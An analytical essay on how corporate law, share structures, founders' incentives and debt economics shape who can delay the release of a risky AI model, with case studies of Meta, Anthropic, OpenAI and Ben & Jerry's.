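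Suppose a pension fund owns 0.1% of every listed company. If a decision earns Meta $1 billion and costs other listed companies $3 billion, the fund gains $1 million on its Meta shares and loses $3 million on the others. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, whose Meta shares were worth about $67.6 billion, would gain from the same decision.

The complaint relied on internal documents that a whistleblower had disclosed. According to press reports, Meta's own research found that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. Meta had also promoted reshared posts to raise engagement, although staff warned that this made discussion on Facebook angrier. The board pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety. McRitchie compared that sum with the $44 billion Meta spent buying back its own shares in 2021.

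He also argued that the directors' large holdings of Meta shares gave them a conflict of interest with diversified shareholders. If he was right, the directors would have to prove that Meta's whole business model was entirely fair. As a fallback, he proposed applying the new duty only to companies large enough to affect the whole economy. The directors replied that they ran Meta for the benefit of its shareholders as such, because Delaware law required it.

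Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true, so he did not decide whether Meta had harmed anyone. He admitted that no Delaware court had said outright that directors serve shareholders only as investors in that one company. He thought the point was too basic to need saying.

Laster inferred the rule from how courts decided other cases. Many of Revlon's noteholders had been shareholders weeks before, and some probably still were, yet the Supreme Court gave their interests as noteholders no weight. In *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), a company bought back retired executives' shares for $162.46 each, shortly before a sale that brought the remaining shareholders about $700 a share. The directors owed the retirees no fiduciary duty in the buyback because a contract governed it. Courts reviewing takeovers ask whether the seller's shareholders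 received enough. A shareholder who owned equal parts of the buyer and the seller would hardly care about the price, but Laster found no case in which a court took that into account.

Laster took McRitchie's policy argument more seriously. Companies do profit from harming outsiders, as a factory does when it pollutes a river. But an investor who owns every competitor in a market also gains if they all raise their prices, which is bad for the public. Laster took this objection from the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who also doubt that people who cannot agree as voters on how to fix social problems would do any better as shareholders. And if Delaware tried to regulate such harms through its company law, companies could incorporate in another state. Laster preferred direct regulation, and pointed out that a company can already adopt McRitchie's model in its charter.

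That last suggestion offers little to investors in an existing company. A charter amendment generally needs the board's approval as well as a shareholder vote, and Zuckerberg held a majority of Meta's votes with 13.6% of its shares. The objection about competition is stronger, though less so for catastrophes, which would hurt both diversified investors and the public. If an AI system caused a disaster, a pension fund could lose money on almost everything it owns. Under *McRitchie*, the directors of an ordinary AI company must consider that loss only to the extent that it would hurt their own company.

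The ruling also bears on the suspicion that leaders' shareholdings distort their judgment. Delaware courts generally treat a director's large shareholding as a reason to trust her, because she gains when the other shareholders gain. They do not count it as a conflict of interest if her shares also tempt her to dismiss a danger to outsiders.

### When a controlling shareholder deals with the company

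Courts are more suspicious when a controlling shareholder gets something that the other shareholders do not. Suppose Larkfield, in which Mara still owns 60%, buys a company she wholly owns. For every dollar Larkfield overpays, she gains a dollar as the seller and loses only 60 cents as a shareholder.

Until 2025, Mara needed approval from both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the minority shareholders for the business judgment rule to protect such a deal. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in 2024, in a case about the dating company Match, that this requirement applied to all deals in which a controller received a special benefit. The legislature overrode that decision in March 2025, and either approval is now enough if it meets the statute's conditions. A deal that takes the company private by buying out the other shareholders still needs both. A controller who gets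 neither approval must show that the deal was fair.

The amendments also make it harder to challenge the committee. If a listed company's board has found a director independent under stock exchange rules, courts now presume that she has no conflict, though a plaintiff can try to prove otherwise. A committee's approval can stand even if a court finds that one member had a conflict, as long as a majority of the disinterested members approved the deal.

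Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder of Clearway Energy, challenged the new law within weeks. He claimed that Clearway had overpaid its majority shareholder when it bought a wind energy asset for $117 million. A committee had approved the purchase, but the minority shareholders had not voted on it. He argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away the Court of Chancery's power to grant remedies. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments. It reasoned that the Court of Chancery can still hear such claims and that the legislature can change the rules that decide them. It also allowed the legislature to apply the new rules to past deals, except where a lawsuit was pending by February 17, 2025.

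Since 2025, founders who control Delaware AI companies have faced less legal risk when they do business with those companies. The change makes little difference to a founder who pushes for a faster product release. She gains the same amount per share as other shareholders, so the business judgment rule would normally have protected her decision before 2025 too.

### What lenders can enforce, and when

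While a company is solvent, its lenders have contractual rights but no fiduciary claims against its directors. For some years, lawyers thought this changed when a company neared insolvency. They relied on *Credit Lyonnais v. Pathe* (1991), a dispute over control of the heavily indebted film studio MGM. William Allen, then head of the Court of Chancery, wrote that the board of a company near insolvency owes its duty to the whole enterprise and is not merely the shareholders' agent.

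Allen explained the problem with an example. A company owes its bondholders $12 million, and its only asset is a $51 million court award that the other side has appealed. The company has a 25% chance of keeping the full award, a 70% chance of keeping $4 million and a 5% chance of getting nothing. The other side offers to settle for $17.5 million.

| Expected value to | Continue the appeal | Settle |
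|---|---|---|
| Bondholders | $5.80 million | $12.00 million |
| Shareholders | $9.75 million | $5.50 million |
| Company as a whole | $15.55 million | $17.50 million |

To shareholders, the appeal is worth 25% of $39 million, the amount left from the full award after the company repays its bondholders. Settling is worth almost $2 million more to the company than appealing, but shareholders would rather appeal because the bondholders bear most of the loss if the appeal fails. Allen thought directors who cared for the whole enterprise could properly settle.

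Creditors then tried to turn this permission into a duty they could enforce. Economists later used the ruling to measure whether such a duty changes how companies behave. The Delaware Supreme Court ended the creditors' attempt in 2007, in *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation, Inc. v. Gheewalla*. According to VanHofwegen, Clearwire had agreed to buy radio spectrum licenses from the foundation and other holders for more than $24 million. Clearwire later ran out of money, and the foundation sued Clearwire's directors for favoring the shareholders. The court held that directors of a solvent company continue to serve the company and its shareholders, even when insolvency is near.

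Once a company is insolvent, its creditors can bring a derivative suit, which is a claim on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. Laster explains that creditors gain this right because an extra dollar of company value now goes to them. If Larkfield is worth $5 million and owes $6 million, the next dollar goes to its bondholders, so they have the same reason to police the directors that shareholders had before. Even then, the directors owe no duty to the bondholders themselves.

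*Quadrant v. Vertin* clarified when creditors can sue and how little they can achieve by suing. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Revisits Creditor Derivative Standing* reports that Quadrant, a creditor of Athilon Capital, complained among other things that Athilon's directors had repaid debts to the company's shareholder while Athilon was insolvent. In 2015, Laster held that a creditor must show that the company was insolvent when the suit was filed, but that the company's later recovery does not end the case. Hunton & Williams' *DE Court Addresses Creditor Standing to Bring Derivative Suits* (2015) says a creditor can use the balance sheet to show insolvency and need not prove that recovery was hopeless.

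An earlier ruling in the same case, in 2014, limits what creditors gain from this. According to LexPlug's *Quadrant Structured Products Company, Ltd. v. Vertin*, payments to an insider can trigger the entire fairness test, but the business judgment rule generally protects a risky strategy, even at an insolvent company. Creditors also cannot sue merely because directors kept a failing company going and ran up more debt. They can therefore challenge an owner who takes money out of an insolvent AI company much more easily than one who risks its remaining assets on a new model.

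For this purpose, Delaware courts compare debts with a reasonable market value of the company's assets. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion when it listed, so its creditors are far from having these rights. If confidence in AI collapsed, creditors of some companies could gain them without any new borrowing. Amazon has only contractual rights as a holder of Anthropic's unconverted notes, though Anthropic's directors owe it fiduciary duties as a shareholder.

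UK law protects creditors somewhat earlier than Delaware law does. In *BTI v. Sequana* (2022), a company had paid its parent a €135 million dividend while it was solvent but faced an uncertain bill for cleaning up pollution. It became insolvent almost ten years later. The UK Supreme Court held that directors must consider creditors' interests once the company is insolvent or close to it, or once an insolvent liquidation or administration (a court-supervised rescue) is probable. A real risk of insolvency later is not enough, so the claim over the dividend failed. Directors must give creditors' interests more weight as the company's position worsens, and must put them first once insolvent liquidation or administration is inevitable. As in Delaware, directors still owe this duty to the company, and creditors cannot normally enforce it themselves.

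### Public benefit corporations

Delaware has offered founders another legal form, the public benefit corporation, since August 2013, according to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires such a company to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The board must balance that benefit with the interests of shareholders and other affected people, so directors need not justify pursuing it as a route to profit.

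The statute makes a director's balancing of these interests very hard to challenge. Under section 365, she satisfies her duty to shareholders and the company if her decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict does not act disloyally or in bad faith by failing to balance the interests, so a charter clause can excuse her from damages even if she loses the case.

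Only shareholders can bring such a case. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by an AI system might sue under other laws, but not because the board struck the wrong balance. Section 367 also requires the plaintiffs to own, together, at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, 2% of its shares would have cost about $22 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. A listing therefore lets many more investors sue, though courts still judge directors by the same lenient test.

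That test protects a board that favors profit as much as one that favors safety. The company must report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but the board sets the objectives and chooses the standards for measuring them. This corporate form gives directors who want to be cautious more legal protection but does little to compel other directors to be cautious.

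### A board that delays a profitable model

Suppose Larkfield has a new model that should earn $4 million in its first six months. Its engineers report that the model sometimes mistranslates drug doses. The board reads the report, questions the engineers and postpones the release by six months. An early investor sues over the lost profit.

Under an ordinary charter, the investor will almost certainly lose, because the directors informed themselves, gained nothing personally, and can argue that a fatal error would bring lawsuits and drive away hospitals. This would be true even if the fault later turned out to be trivial.

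The directors would be less safe if the minutes recorded that they expected the delay to make shareholders permanently poorer, saw no benefit to Larkfield, and chose it anyway for the good of humanity. The founders of craigslist got into legal trouble for being that frank. A company's lawyers would therefore advise its leaders to explain caution as good business, which it often is, so such explanations are weak evidence of what the leaders care about. Here the law affects how directors justify the delay more than whether they can choose it.

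Larkfield is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose includes safe translation, so it could record the humanitarian reason openly. It has 1.1 million shares after its funding round, so an investor with fewer than 22,000 (2%) could not challenge how the board balanced competing interests unless other shareholders joined the suit. If the board had instead released the model at once to earn the $4 million, a patient could not have sued it for neglecting the public benefit, and a shareholder with enough shares would have faced the same lenient test.

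Now suppose Larkfield is worth $5 million and owes $6 million. Its bondholders could bring a derivative suit over the delay, but the business judgment rule would still protect directors who were informed and had no conflict. It probably would not protect them if Mara had arranged the delay so that another of her companies could sell a rival product first. In the UK, directors in this position would have to consider the bondholders' interests, and a delay that served only the public would be harder to defend.

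The bondholders would probably do better to rely on their contract. Six months without the new revenue could leave Larkfield with less than the $1 million in cash its covenant requires. The bondholders could then demand immediate repayment, whatever the directors' reasons for the delay and whichever charter Larkfield had. To avoid that, the board might have to release the model early, even though a court would have let it wait.

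## What charters, voting rules and pay plans show about AI company leaders

Courts leave the decision to delay a model to a company's board, so it matters who chooses the directors and what those people would lose by waiting. Anthropic and OpenAI have given much of the power to choose directors to people whose job is to protect a mission. Fried and Reiter (2026) call such people guardians in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. Guardians pick their own successors and can overrule investors.

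### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh safety against profit. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it did not feel this freedom was enough for the problems it foresaw from very powerful AI, so it created a trust that elects most of the board. According to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, the company also asked shareholders to approve a special share for its seven co-founders before its 2026 listing. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the resulting share classes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

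| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
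| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Its trustees serve one-year terms, choose their own successors and are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic. In October 2026 they were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' careers support that description, but their main task is to pick directors, who can hire people who understand the models.

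The trust can lose its majority by leaving a board seat empty. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026 and that the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors from the trust and three elected by other shareholders, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time. The charter also required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

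The Class F share gives the co-founders control of almost everything else that shareholders decide, including the board seats the trust doesn't fill. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses when fewer than three of the seven have belonged to the founders' company for 90 days. Until then, issuing new shares cannot dilute it, and each founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep a say in how the share is voted. The filing warns Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

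*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a "failsafe" that lets a supermajority of stockholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent, though the required supermajority grows over time. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Rijo reports that employees lose their voting stock if they join a competitor, so the votes stay with people who work at Anthropic. If Mowshowitz is right, the override may now be easier for insiders to use than for the outside investors it originally protected.

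Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the exchange's usual rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. Once the Class F share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow any outsider trying to take over the board.

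Meta's arrangement is simpler because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and no trust elects directors against his wishes. The other shareholders could not outvote him whether he decided to hold back a model or release it. Similar founder control is common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's arrangement is unusual because its founders' controlling vote doesn't depend on how many shares they own, and because a trust elects most of the directors.

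### OpenAI's board crisis and the 2025 conversion

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 its directors moved the business into a company that could accept investment but capped investors' returns. The directors told investors it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation." The nonprofit's directors kept full control, and Fried and Reiter think they held little or no equity. Microsoft eventually owned 49% of the company and committed up to $13 billion, but it could not vote out any of the directors.

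On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of the dismissal minutes beforehand. Reports at the time linked the decision partly to worries that Altman was commercializing products too quickly, though personal conflicts may also have mattered. When an executive protested that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die, one director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission.

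Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and their colleagues. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman, also signed it. On November 22, five days after the dismissal, the board agreed to bring Altman back, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him kept a seat.

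The board had all the legal power it needed, but it could not make employees stay. They could move to a rich company that had promised to hire them, and the investors, who had no votes, could encourage them to leave. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who left the board, later argued in *The Economist* that AI companies must not govern themselves.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the profit cap and take control of the business away from the nonprofit. SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the nonprofit, accepted the end of the cap but insisted that the nonprofit stay in control. OpenAI completed the restructuring on those terms in October 2025.

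The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. Holders of two-thirds of the other votes can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months, but the foundation chooses their replacements. It can also veto changes to the company's mission and certain major transactions. Under the charter, directors "must solely consider the Mission" on safety and security issues, so they cannot weigh shareholders' returns. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, balance their company's mission with shareholders' returns.

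The foundation's safety committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, which matters because the two boards otherwise have nearly the same members, including Altman. The attorneys general can step in if the foundation fails to keep its commitments, a power they lack at Anthropic.

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, also challenged it in court. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit, claiming that they had broken a founding agreement. He dropped that suit in June and filed a similar one in August, which was still under way in early May 2026, when Fried and Reiter published their paper.

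### What the leaders own and have promised to give away

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found in the registration statement that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds between 232 million and 244 million shares, including a small number of options and stock awards. Dario Amodei's stake is the sixth-largest, at 240.6 million shares. At the offering price of $83, his stake was worth about $20 billion and all seven together about $140 billion. Amodei also votes 4.6 million shares that he has already given to charitable funds.

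Amodei's pay for 2025 was $18 million, mostly in stock (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*). He gained $3.4 billion on paper on the first day of trading, when the shares closed $14.17 above the offering price. A rise of seven and a half cents in the share price is worth as much to him as his 2025 pay. His financial incentives therefore come almost entirely from shares he already owns, rather than from his salary and annual awards.

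The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, or about $112 billion at the offering price. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. If Amodei keeps his pledge, he will still own about 48 million shares, worth $4 billion at $83 a share, and gain $48 million for every dollar the price rises.

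The pledge weakens the explanation that founders promote AI to get money to spend on themselves. It does much less to reduce their interest in the share price, because a higher price would give them more money for the causes they want to fund. A founder may even find it easier to justify a bold forecast when most of the profit would go to charity.

Anthropic has extended this kind of incentive to its staff. About half take part in a program that matches the shares they pledge to charity. For longer-serving employees, the company adds three shares for every one pledged, so four go to charity and a $1 rise in the share price adds $4 to the gift. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock.

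Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares into its Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% that the company's value rises above a baseline. Canelakes cites a report that the baseline is the offering price, which would put the next threshold at about $124.50 a share. The fund's shares carry no votes, and Anthropic hasn't said when it will start giving the money away.

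OpenAI's foundation has a similar interest in its company's value. In the 2025 conversion, it received 26% of the shares and a right to more if the company reaches a valuation milestone. At OpenAI's November 2026 valuation, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, though new share sales may have reduced the percentage. The people who can halt a release may own no shares themselves, but they run a charity whose budget depends on the company's success.

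Altman's position in 2023 differed from Amodei's. OpenAI's nonprofit classed him as an independent director, and its rules barred independent directors from any financial interest in the business, so his conduct that year is hard to attribute to a personal stake in OpenAI's share price. But an executive without equity can still gain a lot from appearing to lead the most important company in the world. Running OpenAI brought Altman influence, fame and the loyalty of people who could build a rival, and when he lost the job, Microsoft offered him a new laboratory within three days.

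Restrictions on selling determine when shareholders can turn a high share price into cash. Anthropic's October filing listed all seven founders as selling stockholders but left the amounts blank. Most holders must wait up to 180 days after the offering to sell. That period ends in mid-May 2027, or sooner if the company reports its first-quarter results before then. The founders must wait up to a year, although they can sell part of their holdings after about 180 days. With those dates, readers can check whether the founders' claims about AI grow bolder just before they can sell.

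### Whether guardians do too little or too much

Most scholars of these arrangements expect the people guarding a company's mission to yield to pressure for profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes employees paid in shares as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about a social mission, and concludes that drift toward profit may be inevitable. After the OpenAI crisis, the law professor Roberto Tallarita argued that a company that needs huge investments would struggle to restrain the profit motive, however creative its governance. Gad Weiss adds that investors who supply money in stages can demand, before each payment, that the company give safety less attention.

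Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but worry that they may also do too much. Nobody can vote the guardians out, and their pay cannot be tied to success because "benefiting humanity" has no agreed measure. They might therefore hurt both investors and their own cause. Fried and Reiter call this Ben & Jerry's risk, after the only company they know of that tried such guardians before OpenAI.

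When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors control the ice cream maker's board. These directors chose their own successors and looked after the company's social mission and brand, while Unilever ran its operations and finances. For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

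Several US states sold their Unilever securities in response, and years of lawsuits followed. The directors' attempt to end the ice cream sales there led Unilever in 2022 to give the Israeli licensee everything it needed to continue them permanently. According to Fried and Reiter, Unilever lost far more in market value during the dispute than Ben & Jerry's was worth, though other factors may also have contributed to the fall. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.

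They see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly destroyed the company, Altman kept his job, and Sutskever and other researchers with a reputation for caution eventually left to start competitors. They write that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe as a result". This part of the argument is weaker than the ice cream story, because nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if the board had never acted, or whether cautious researchers do more good inside one large company than in several smaller ones.

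The OpenAI crisis also supports the scholars on the other side. The directors ignored profit completely on a Friday, but had given in to employees and investors by the following Wednesday. Ben & Jerry's directors also lost after Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025. The new owner, Magnum, imposed a retroactive term limit that removed the chair and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. Former directors have challenged Magnum's changes in court.

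In both cases the guardians lost once the dispute became public and expensive, which supports the view that guardians will usually do too little. But two companies are a tiny sample, and guardians' successes may go unnoticed. A director who persuades a chief executive to run another month of tests does not make the news, and similar things may have happened often during Ben & Jerry's twenty years without a public dispute.

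Because Anthropic's override lets others dismiss the trustees, the trustees are less likely to wreck the company, but also less likely to insist on a costly delay. The override also gives employees a formal vote. OpenAI's staff defeated its board by threatening to resign. If Anthropic's trustees tried to remove a popular chief executive, employees might be able to use their vote instead.

Investors' demands and regulators' conditions may matter more than they do in either theory. SoftBank's money helped end OpenAI's profit cap, and the attorneys general kept the nonprofit in control when OpenAI wanted to end that control. One of the two authors told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if this structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. Such a request would be strong evidence for drift, especially if the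 attorneys general agreed to it.

### What a 90-day delay would involve

Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test comes if the public benefit becomes costly. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that boards test this in advance by asking the finance chief, before approving a launch, what would happen if the company delayed it for 90 days. Sharma adds that directors should know who can order the delay, who can override it and what happens to anyone who ignores it.

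Anthropic's bills are large but affordable. About $8.4 billion of its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft would fall within the 90 days. It could defer its rent on Broadcom's equipment by issuing notes. The SpaceXAI contracts will cost about $9 billion over the same period once all their capacity is running. Ending them takes 90 days' notice, so cancelling on the first day of the delay would save nothing before it ended.

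Even if the delay also cost Anthropic a fifth of its quarterly revenue, or $3.4 billion, and Google held back funding, Anthropic's cash after the listing would easily cover the total cost of the delay.

The leaders' own losses could be much larger relative to what they earn. If the delay led investors to cut the share price by 10% from $83, Amodei would lose about $2 billion on paper, more than a hundred times his 2025 pay. The charities that stand to receive his shares would also lose. He might well accept this, since he would still be extremely rich and the price could recover. But a board that asked him only whether the company could afford to wait would overlook the strongest financial pressure on him.

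A team at Anthropic tests each new model for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company can then delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, Amodei, as chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. The board and the trust must both approve the assessment when Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models already create similar risks.

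Anthropic's rules make it easier for a cautious chief executive to resist investors than for a cautious board to resist the chief executive. If Amodei wanted the delay, he would be hard to overrule, because public shareholders cannot outvote the founders and have no vote on the directors whom the trust elects. If he wanted to launch and the directors wanted to wait, they could order him to stop or dismiss him, but the staff might then rebel, or the founders and employees might overrule the trust.

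OpenAI's rules make it easier to stop a release against the chief executive's wishes, because the foundation's safety committee can order a halt itself. The delay could be harder to fund, because missing a launch during a private funding round might lower the price investors would pay. At Meta, stopping a release would depend entirely on whether Zuckerberg agreed.

Sharma also wants clear penalties for managers who bypass a safeguard, but Anthropic's outside shareholders have little power to enforce its trust agreement. To do so, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. A stake that size could cost up to $110 billion at the offering price, whereas a shareholder with $2 million of stock can challenge how the board balances profit against the public benefit. The trustees, the company and the holder of the Class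 F share can enforce the agreement without a 10% stake. Because the founders would run the company and control the Class F share, the trustees would probably have to bring the case if the founders ignored the trust.

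## What economic theory predicts about debt, high valuations and public statements

Charters and voting rules determine who can delay a model, and economic theory describes what those people gain or lose by delaying it. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in 1958 that, without taxes or bankruptcy costs, a company is worth the same whether it borrows or sells shares. They assumed that this choice doesn't change what the company does with the money.

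Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, dropped that assumption. Managers who own only part of a company, or who run it on borrowed money, make different decisions from those who own all of it. The paper calls the resulting losses agency costs. They include what investors spend on monitoring managers, what managers spend on reassuring investors, and the value lost despite both. According to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), the idea behind this work is that individuals pursue their own objectives and organizations have to manage the resulting conflicts.

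### Gambling with the lenders' money

A hypothetical company owes its creditors 100 and must choose between two projects before the debt falls due. The safe project will certainly leave it worth 110. The gamble has an even chance of leaving it worth 180 or 20.

| | Safe project | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creditors receive | 100 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
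| Shareholders receive | 10 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Company as a whole | 110 | 180 | 20 | 100 |

On average, the gamble makes the company 10 poorer, but it makes the shareholders 30 richer because the creditors lose 40. Economists use the term risk-shifting for taking gambles whose gains go to shareholders and whose losses fall on creditors. The appeal over the $51 million court award in *Credit Lyonnais* gave shareholders the same incentive. Jensen and Meckling compare the owner to someone who plays poker with borrowed money and can lose only a small stake of his own. They write that this is why nobody will lend $100 million to a firm in which the entrepreneur has invested $10,000.

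In their basic model, the two projects cost the same and have the same total value, but one has more variable results. The owner sells bonds first and picks the project afterward, and the bondholders cannot stop her from switching. Her shares then work like an option to buy the company back from its creditors by paying off the debt. Such an option is worth more when the project's results are more variable.

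The owner profits from the switch only if the lenders don't foresee it. If they do, they will pay just 60 for a promise of 100 (ignoring interest), so she ends up with 60 in cash and shares worth 40, a total of 100. If she could guarantee the safe project, lenders would pay the full 100 and her shares would be worth 10, for a total of 110. She therefore bears the loss of 10 herself and should be willing to pay up to that much to commit to the safe project. Covenants and independent audits can partly commit her to it. But a covenant that ruled out every risky choice would have to cover most of the business, and Jensen and Meckling point out that the lenders would then practically be managing it.

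The model also implies that leaders will sound more cautious to lenders than to shareholders, at least until they have the loan.

The temptation to gamble shrinks quickly as shareholders have more to lose. If the company in the example had another 60 in cash, its shareholders would receive 70 on average from either project. With more than 60, they would prefer the safe one. At the offering price, Anthropic's shares were worth more than $1 trillion, so its shareholders would bear almost all of the loss from a failed model. The companies that lease chips to Anthropic rely on borrowing, but they have few opportunities to gamble. The theory fits a data center builder with large debts and few customers much better, especially after its share price has fallen.

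Shareholders can escape part of a loss even when their company has no debt. Suppose a debt-free company is worth 100, and its new product has a one-in-ten chance of causing 1,000 of damage to strangers. Even if courts make the company pay everything it has, its shareholders' expected loss is 10, while the expected damage is 100. Jensen and Meckling observe that limited liability moves risk onto others without removing it. They were writing about creditors, but the same arithmetic applies to victims of an AI disaster. A strong balance sheet does little to change it if the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

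### Refusing a sound investment

Debt can also make a company too reluctant to invest. Myers's working paper *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1976), published as an article in 1977, analyzed what economists now call debt overhang, in which a company refuses a worthwhile investment because the returns would go to existing creditors.

Suppose a company has assets of 60 and owes 100. It has a project that costs 20 and is certain to return 25. If the shareholders put in the 20, the company will be worth 85, all of which belongs to the creditors. The shareholders would lose 20 on a project that makes a profit of 5, so they refuse.

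Both sides could gain from a deal. If the creditors cut the debt to 63, the shareholders would invest 20 and keep 22, and the creditors would receive 63 instead of 60. Myers thought such deals possible but costly. Creditors need to know what the project is worth, but they cannot rely on the managers' estimate, because shareholders get a better deal if the project looks poor. A leader in this position therefore has a financial reason to understate her company's prospects, at least to creditors.

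Myers assumes that managers act for shareholders, the new money comes from shareholders, and the old debt falls due after the company must decide whether to invest. Short-term loans reduce the problem because the company can renegotiate before it invests. Covenants that restrict dividends also help, since shareholders are more willing to invest money they cannot take out. Myers compares a borrower who accepts such limits to Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens.

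The order in which creditors are repaid also matters. A new lender with first claim on the project could provide the 20 and be repaid 22. The old creditors would gain 3 and the shareholders would lose nothing. Hackbarth and Mauer (2009) argue that companies can ease these conflicts by choosing how old and new debt rank in priority. Financing chips through a separate company has a similar effect, because the rent on those chips repays the lenders who financed them.

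Myers seems to predict the opposite of what Jensen and Meckling predict, but both effects can occur in one company. Suppose the company with assets of 60 could instead spend the 20 on a project with a one-in-ten chance of returning 250 and a nine-in-ten chance of returning nothing. The average return is 25, the same as for the safe project. Success would leave the shareholders with 210 after the debt is paid, so their average payoff would be 21. Because that is more than the 20 they would put in, they would fund this project even though they refused to fund the safe one.

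Myers counts maintenance, training and research as investments of this kind, because a company can choose to skip them. In an AI company close to insolvency, careful testing would resemble the sure project if it mainly prevented losses that creditors would bear. An ambitious new model would resemble the long shot. The company might therefore cut safety work and upkeep while still paying for the next training run.

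This theory also helps explain why AI developers have sold so many shares. Myers divides a company's value into assets it already has and opportunities to invest later. A company can borrow less against the opportunities, because it may never pursue them if it gets into trouble. Beyond some point, offering a higher interest rate can reduce how much lenders will provide, since the larger repayment makes the company more likely to abandon good projects.

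### Debt as a brake on spending

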